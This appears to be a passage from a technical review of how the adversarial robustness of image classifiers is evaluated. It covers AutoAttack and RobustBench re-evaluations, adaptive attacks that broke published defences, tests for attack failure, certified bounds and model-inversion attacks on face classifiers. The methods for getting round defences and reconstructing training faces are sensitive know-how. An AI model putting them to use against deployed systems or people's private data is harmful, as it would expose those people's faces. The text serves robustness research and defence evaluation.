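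Running four different attacks matters more than the step size. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell 89 points short of the best attack. The worst shortfall was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. Used alone, every attack except the last would have badly overestimated the robustness of some defence.

### Why the separated network failed

The table shows results for the released network at 8/255. The PGD attacks used cross-entropy.

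| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.16 |
| Published result listed by Croce and Hein | 32.32 |
| PGD, 100 steps of ε/10, 5 starts | 17.04 |
| PGD, 100 steps of ε/4, 5 starts | 13.79 |
| PGD, 100 steps of 2ε, 5 starts | 4.39 |
| Square | 33.91 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1.13 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.71 |
| AutoAttack | 0.28 |

The tables of Mustafa and colleagues don't include the clean accuracy of 89.16% or the published 32.32%. Their three versions had clean accuracies of 90.45%, 91.28% and 91.89%, and accuracies under PGD of 27.2%, 42.5% and 46.7%. The released network may therefore differ from those in the paper, as with Adversarial Logit Pairing, so the 0.28% doesn't directly refute the 46.7%. But it makes the 46.7% hard to believe, because that figure came from the same short attacks.

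Premise 2, that the attacks had converged, was far from true. PGD with the original relative step size but 100 steps and five starts reduced accuracy to 17.0%, and larger steps reduced it to 4.4%. PGD with the margin loss and steps of $2\varepsilon$ also gave 4.4%, so changing the loss made little difference. Better use of ordinary PGD would have exposed most of the problem. Targeted attacks then fooled the network on nearly all the remaining images.

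The transfer attacks did not reveal the weakness. The strongest version in the paper kept an accuracy of about 88% against them, while Square, which also uses no gradients from the target network, reduced the released network's accuracy to 33.9%. Even that result could have seemed reassuring, because it is slightly higher than the published 32.3% and would still have suggested that the white-box attack was stronger.

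### The results for other defences

Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random elements, trained for robustness under the L∞ or L2 norm. Under AutoAttack, 48 of them had lower accuracy than published. The median reduction was 3.9 percentage points.

| Reduction from published accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Up to 1 point | 4 |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
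| More than 30 points | 8 |

The one exception came from a paper by Qin and colleagues, who reported 52.81% accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. Their original test used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. A thorough white-box test can therefore give a figure that a later evaluation barely changes.

Models with random elements did worse. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six such models. For three of the six, Auto-PGD averaged the gradient over 20 random draws. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

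The re-evaluation also changed which defences seemed best. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, 16 had a published accuracy under attack above the 47.04% listed for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, nine of those 16 scored higher than that network and seven scored lower. The model with the highest published figure, 68.7%, ranked 17th with 36.45%.

The models that did best used variants of adversarial training, and the top two also used additional training data. The best model kept 59.53% accuracy when retested, compared with 62.5% in its original paper. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness of the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the cross-entropy loss. That defence's accuracy fell from a published 55.0% to 43.48% with adversarial training, and from 31.4% to zero without it.

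On MNIST, the most robust model under AutoAttack was trained to be provably robust. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. A proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's estimate is at most 0.64 points above the true robust accuracy. Most of the other models have no such proof, and their AutoAttack figures may be further from the true values.

### Mądry's network, TRADES and feature scattering

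Mądry and colleagues had tested their CIFAR-10 network with PGD and transfer attacks, and it held up well against later attacks. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 44.04%, which is 3 points below the published figure that Croce and Hein list and less than 2 points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with 20-step PGD. Gowal and colleagues had already reduced it to about 44% with the MultiTargeted attack.

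Researchers have since attacked this network many times. In 2021, Croce and colleagues, who created the RobustBench leaderboard, noted that the best attack on it was only 0.03 points stronger than the second best. This suggests attacks of the kinds tried so far have little room to improve. But they also warned that new attacks may be tuned to a few popular networks, so success on those networks is weaker evidence of how well the attacks would work elsewhere.

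TRADES, a form of adversarial training from 2019, also survived re-testing. Its training loss separates ordinary accuracy from stability:

$$L(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second measures how much a perturbation can change the predicted probabilities $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the released TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. Gowal and colleagues had already found 53.07% with MultiTargeted.

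That result covers one trained network and does not guarantee that the method is robust with other settings. In the review *AUTO-ART*, the independent researcher Talluri (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES in 2025. According to this account, whether masking occurs depends on the batch size, the learning rate and $\beta$, and the proposed remedy is to add Gaussian noise during training. Researchers who use TRADES as a baseline should therefore test their own trained copy with strong attacks, because gradient masking in that copy would distort the comparison.

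Feature scattering, by contrast, fell from a published 60.6% to 36.64%, close to the result of the combined white-box attacks in the paper on adversarial distributional training. In this case, a black-box attack did show that a gradient attack had missed adversarial examples, because Square left 59.1% accuracy while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 64.4%. Square still overestimated the network's accuracy by more than 22 points.

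### Rankings that change with the test

The perturbation budget can also decide which defence looks better. In tests by Mustafa and colleagues under white-box MI-FGSM, their network without adversarial training was more accurate than the one by Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.01 (64.3% against 61.5%) but less accurate at 0.02 (42.3% against 46.7%).

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), by Dong, Fu and colleagues, tested 16 defences with 15 attacks. They found that the ranking of the defences could change with the perturbation budget and the number of attack iterations.

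The defences' order may really change with the perturbation budget, because one may be more robust to small perturbations and another to larger ones. But true robust accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't depend on how long an attack runs, so if the order changes with the number of iterations, the shorter attack had not converged on at least one of the networks.

Croce and colleagues criticise this benchmark for leaving out some of the strongest defences and attacks available at the time. In a few cases, its results suggested higher robustness than the original papers had reported. Those figures are valid upper bounds, but looser than those already published, and should not be used to rank the defences.

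### Which defences get tested again

In Croce and Hein's tests, 13 of 49 models lost more than 10 points. The models were not a random sample, so we can't use that proportion to estimate how many published defences would lose as much if tested properly.

The models came mainly from papers at leading conferences. Forty-two were publicly available, authors supplied four more, and Croce and Hein retrained three with released code. Several other authors did not reply or could not provide a model or code. The sample is likely to understate how often defences fail if researchers share models more readily when they trust their own results, but it may overstate the failure rate if testers choose defences with surprisingly high claimed robustness. We don't know which effect is larger.

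The 13 large reductions came from only ten papers, three of which contributed two models each, so the models are not independent of one another. The sample also includes two models from papers that a conference had rejected, and both lost more than 20 points.

The published accuracies also don't come from one standard test. Croce and Hein's tables list them without the attacks used to measure them, so the tables can't show how often defences that passed the full suite of strengthened white-box attacks and MI-FGSM transfer survived later testing. But the defences of Mustafa and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues show that a defence that passes can either survive or fail when tested again.

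RobustBench also selects its entries, excluding models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues exclude these designs because they often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and because no standard test works reliably on them. The leaderboard therefore compares the defences it admits more fairly, but it is weak evidence of how often new defences fail in general.

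### The RobustBench record

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and by the best result from any other attack its maintainers know of. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the researchers who submitted the model. They also flag a result as potentially unreliable if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Square runs only on images that the gradient attacks failed to fool, so this is a per-image version of the black-box check.

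The flag came from one network whose published accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.5%, and the Square attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square from 30 random starts reduced it further, to 7.4%.

At the last confirmed update, the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 was 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues set it in 2024 with a large network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench listed it first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first that June. The same network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so even the top-ranked defence loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy under small perturbations.

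MeanSparse, the entry in second place, had a higher AutoAttack score. It takes the record-holding network and suppresses small deviations of its features from their average, which appeared to raise its accuracy under attack to 75.28%. When testers combined Auto-PGD with BPDA's smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

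## Adaptive attacks, tests of the attack itself and proofs

MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness until testers adapted an attack to its design. Premise 5 requires that no such adapted attack would do better. A fixed set of attacks can't support that premise, because a new defence may violate an assumption those attacks rely on.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which an undefended network's logits are rounded to very fine steps. The network's predictions and adversarial examples stay almost the same, but its gradients become zero or undefined, so PGD fails. One published defence accidentally had a similar flaw. It passed its output through $\log(\exp(y))$, which mathematically equals $y$ but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that step allowed attacks to break the defence.

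A query attack would still work on the rounded network, because it only compares outputs. Adding random choices to the network would hamper that attack too. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which query attacks failed. Each new attack fixes one weakness in a suite, but the next defence may expose another. Designers who try many variants of a defence and keep the one with the highest accuracy under a fixed suite may, without intending to, be choosing the variant that best misleads those attacks.

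### The limits of a checklist

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to work out why their defence might stop existing attacks, and then to adapt the attacks accordingly. They consider tests without this adaptation to be of very limited use. Their checklist also includes many standard checks, such as doubling the number of iterations and trying a transfer attack. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations.

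Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. There are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. The list covers the most common flaws as of 18 February 2019. Carlini and colleagues expected other flaws to become common later, so a paper that meets every item may still have a newer flaw.

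By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from three leading conferences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence.

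### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues designed k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen, to make gradients useless on purpose. It replaces the ReLU units of a network and keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k=1$, a layer keeps only its largest output, so it passes on (5.0, 4.9, 1.0) as (5.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image makes the outputs (4.9, 5.0, 1.0), the next layer receives (0, 5.0, 0), which is a very different signal. ReLU would have passed on nearly the same three numbers both times. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version in which each layer kept the largest 10% of its outputs.

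For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts, and some minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation although the claim concerned the L∞ norm. They also transferred adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network. They considered this the strongest black-box attack and ran no query attacks.

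Tramèr and colleagues reply that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start training from different parameters. They add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. By that estimate, the transfer attack was unlikely to contradict either figure.

Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the network's output near one image shows why. Within a 0.1% change to the input, the margin repeatedly stayed roughly constant over a very short distance and then jumped to another level. A gradient describes the slope of one nearly flat stretch and contains no information about the jumps.

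A made-up loss for one pixel value shows the effect. As the value rises, the loss falls steadily by 0.02 per unit but jumps up by 0.12 once per unit. The gradient at the original image is −0.02, so PGD lowers the value. But the loss is 0.1 if the value falls by 4 and 0.9 if it rises by 4, an average slope of +0.1, so PGD should have raised the value.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured the loss over a wider area. At each step, they drew random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255 and evaluated the network at each perturbation and its mirror image, 20,000 points in all. They describe this as a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, as SPSA does. The formula in their paper instead averages the network's own gradients at those points. For a smooth loss, the two estimates agree on average. For the made-up loss, averaging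 gradients would still give −0.02, but the differences would show the upward trend.

After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The attack needed 2 million evaluations per image, which is a lot of computation but possible for a white-box attacker. Adversarial training alone leaves a network far more robust than this, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several combined defences. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

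The same attack would not have been enough for every defence on their list. One of the others adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change too much. Most adversarial examples from standard attacks fail this test because they either lie very close to the boundary between two classes or are classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's, even with noise added. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence, which had been reported to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples, detected none.

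### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence, did well under AutoAttack itself. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. Extra classifiers compute logits from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines these logits by subtracting each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, subtracting each class's highest remaining value across the layers, and taking the third-highest value for each class. A single layer whose logits an attacker has pushed to extreme values should therefore have little influence on the result.

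In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and tested it at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on 100 images, averaged over ten runs because the defence is randomised. The three rows beginning with "PGD on a version without CrossMax" or "Also" each add a change to the attack in the row above.

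| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also more draws, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Even ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped average out the noise. The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version and transferring the examples back to the full defence. A version without CrossMax had been easy to attack, but the transferred examples also worked with CrossMax present, which ruled out CrossMax as the source of the robustness.

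This transfer attack was much stronger than one from an independently trained model because the source model shared everything with the target except the troublesome step. It is effectively a white-box attack, since it needs the defended network's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues had identified this as one of the few settings where transfer can be strong.

The 11% accuracy was measured on only 100 images, so its sampling error is about 6 points either way, but the gap to AutoAttack's 61.8% is far larger. The result applies to the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported slightly higher accuracies for larger networks, some of them adversarially trained, but did not release those networks.

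Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable features of the target class, as often happens with robust models. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's gradients were easy to interpret but that it had little robustness. The same was true of ME-Net, an earlier defence.

The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Perturbations could therefore grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program that has no information about the attack.

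### Indicators of attack failure

An adaptive attack takes skill and time, so it would help to know when the existing attack is inadequate. *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six measurements that a program can take before, during or after a gradient attack, and suggests a fix for the problem each one detects.

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it. The tester should replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA.
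- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by at least 10% on average among 100 random points extremely close to the image. The tester should average over such points.
- **Silent success:** the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not adversarial. The tester should fix the program so that it returns the best image found.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The attack needs more steps or larger ones.
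- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools a simplified version of the defence but not the full one. The tester should attack something closer to the full defence.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even without a perturbation limit. The tester should try a different loss.

Silent success is a programming error that can affect any defence. The paper found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. AutoAttack had a related problem. It returned the original image whenever it failed, which made its output misleading for transfer tests.

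The paper then applied the indicators to seven defences. In every case, at least one indicator flagged the original attack. The table gives accuracy on 100 images under the original attack, under Auto-PGD with two losses, and after the suggested repairs.

| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
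| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on sensitivity to changes | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

On four of the seven defences, the better of the two Auto-PGD versions brought accuracy to within two points of the repaired attack's result, and on two of those four it brought accuracy slightly lower. On the other three defences, Auto-PGD left accuracy 12 to 50 points too high. Neither version was better on every defence, so the choice of loss also mattered.

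For k-winners-take-all, two indicators still gave a warning after the repairs, so the 9% accuracy was probably too high as well. This fits the near-zero accuracies that Tramèr and colleagues reached with ten times as many random points, although the experimental set-ups differed. As we would hope, no indicator gave a warning for an undefended network with 0% accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

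The indicators may also raise false alarms. The paper tested six more models, most from RobustBench, and concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable because the attack failed on some images even with no perturbation limit. But it checked only ten images per model, and one failure was enough for a warning. An attack can also get stuck far from the original image even if it misses no adversarial examples within the small permitted region. The warnings justify trying another attack on these models, but they don't establish that the models are less robust than claimed.

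If the paper's method finds no problems, that doesn't prove there are none. The paper compares the method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't guarantee that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators check for symptoms of a failing attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They change the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models.

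The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region and other random points on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the unchanged layers and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner points, including the original image, one label and the edge points another.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
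5. Run the original attack on the new network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, because its label differs from the original image's. If the attack finds none of them, it is too weak to show whether a network is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's, since unusually large logits can themselves make an attack fail.

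The planted examples must not be too easy to find. If 1% of the permitted region is adversarial, 100 random guesses will find an adversarial example 63% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence that an attack works. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random search with about as many tries as the real attack.

Defences that reject suspicious images need a second version of the test. An attack that ignores the rejection step might pass the ordinary test because the detector rarely rejects the new network's images. In the second version, the attack must instead find an image that the detector rejects. An adequate attack should pass both versions.

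The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere, and the attack found a planted example for only 60% of the images.

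Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it. A passed test gives only limited support, because it shows that the attack can find edge points that a new last layer labels differently, while real adversarial examples may be rarer or harder to reach. The test also needs adapting for networks without an ordinary last layer, and for some designs it may be impossible.

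### Certified lower bounds

A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. A certification method counts an image as robust only if it can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. The share of such images is the certified accuracy, and for the same test images and budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

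Exact verification is too slow for most networks, so many methods compute a cruder bound. In a made-up network, two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, both compute $1+x$ from a single input $x$. The original input is 0, and the attacker may change it to anything from −1 to 1. The correct label leads by $0.5+a-b$. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the lead is always 0.5, and no attack can succeed.

A simple method that tracks each unit separately doesn't account for the fact that they are equal. It bounds both between 0 and 2, so the lead could be as low as $0.5+0-2=-1.5$, and it certifies nothing. With a budget of 0.2, both units lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the lead is at least 0.1 and the method certifies the image. An uncertified image may therefore still be robust. Attacks have the opposite limitation, since an image that survives one may not be robust. Training a network to keep these bounds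 tight helps, but it also restricts what the network can learn.

Randomised smoothing takes a different route. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading label has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

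can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. But an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74, so this guarantee covers L∞ changes only up to about 2.7/255. The method also has to estimate $p$ from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

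Certificates apply only to the images tested and the perturbations stated. Carlini and colleagues point out that, unlike proofs in cryptography, they give no guarantee for any other image. The verification software can also be wrong. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a test suite for neural network verifiers, revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

Certified accuracy is still far below measured accuracy. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best unproven defences often had orders of magnitude more estimated robustness than certified ones, and in 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still found certified defences behind adversarial training. In the 2026 verification competition, the networks tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of about 35%, less than half of the 73.71% measured for the network at the top of RobustBench. These are different networks, and part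 of the difference could come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. A rare exception is the provably robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, which had only 0.64 points between its two bounds.

### The case for fixed suites

Adaptive attacks take more work than a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, which anyone can run on a new network. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, formed hypotheses about why the defence might fail and revised their attacks several times. Adaptive results are also harder to compare, because a difference between two of them may come from the testers' skill, whereas everyone who runs AutoAttack uses the same attacks. Custom code is more likely to contain unnoticed errors, such as the one that let perturbations grow tenfold in the first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere.

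A fixed suite can still give an inaccurate result for a new design, even though these are good reasons to run one. On CIFAR-10, Ensemble everything everywhere had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the TRADES network's 53.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 10.9%. RobustBench would have excluded it because it makes random choices. Shared code also contains errors, as the four attack libraries show.

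A fixed suite of attacks is most useful for comparing defences similar to those it has worked on before, such as adversarially trained networks without random elements. It also sets a minimum standard that takes little effort to check, and a defence that fails it needs no further testing. If a defence has an unusual component, testers should also attack a version with that component removed or smoothed out, then try the resulting adversarial examples on the full defence.

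### Automated evaluation

Researchers disagree about how far a program could design adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues say that these attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have succeeded against all thirteen defences. But they also found that the necessary techniques already existed, and Zhang and colleagues needed no new ones against Ensemble everything everywhere. If the difficulty lies mainly in choosing and combining known techniques, a program could search through the combinations, as Adaptive AutoAttack does with different losses and settings. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Adaptive AutoAttack beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation.

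Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026) combines more than 50 attacks with quick checks that run first. One looks for gradient masking by checking whether an attack has reached a point where the gradient offers no further gain. Another estimates robustness from how well a network separates the classes internally, without running any attack, and is about 30 times faster. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for masking did have it. The ranking from the quick estimate had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, which means that the two put at least about nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order.

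Neither figure measures how well the program would do on a defence that misleads AutoAttack, and agreement with AutoAttack is reassuring only where AutoAttack is right. The 92% is the share of warnings that were correct, so it doesn't show how many masked networks received no warning. The quick estimate has been validated only on convolutional networks, and the results come from one researcher testing his own software.

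Talluri lists the reliability of fixed suites as an open dispute, since new attacks can reverse the order of a leaderboard. Some of his evidence concerns other kinds of perturbation, which a suite for L∞ attacks isn't designed to cover. His report that an attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences is more relevant here. He also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best language-model agent solved 75% of simplified exercises in breaking defences but only 13% of those with real research code.

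### The same error in tests of privacy defences

Fixed attacks have caused similar mistakes in research on privacy. In a model inversion attack on a face classifier, the attacker tries to reconstruct the faces of people in the classifier's training data. The attacker uses an image generator to produce faces and follows the classifier's gradients towards a face that the classifier identifies as the chosen person. If the attack fails, the classifier may protect its training data, or the attack may have been too weak.

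Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers often tested new defences with one standard attack at its published settings, even when the defence altered the gradients that the attack uses. Smith et al. kept the same image generator and classifiers but replaced the attack's loss and raised its initial learning rate tenfold. The table shows the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person, for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

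| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 |

NegLS seemed to protect the training data best of these four under the standard attack, but under the stronger attacks it leaked more than TL-DMI, and Trap-MID was not much better than no defence. The undefended network also leaked more under the stronger attacks, so the new settings did not work only against defences. Across two datasets, the adapted attacks did better in 25 of 26 comparisons on this architecture.

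One of the new losses avoids a known problem with ordinary cross-entropy, which gives almost no gradient once the classifier is confident in the target person. Smith and colleagues used a version that sets the target's desired probability slightly above 1, which the classifier can never reach, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

Another weakness of privacy tests is that a person or a model has to judge whether a reconstructed face is recognisable. Tests of adversarial examples largely avoid this problem because the tester can check the predicted label directly. When Smith and colleagues changed only the classifier that judged the faces, the measured leakage of one adversarially trained network rose from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same images.
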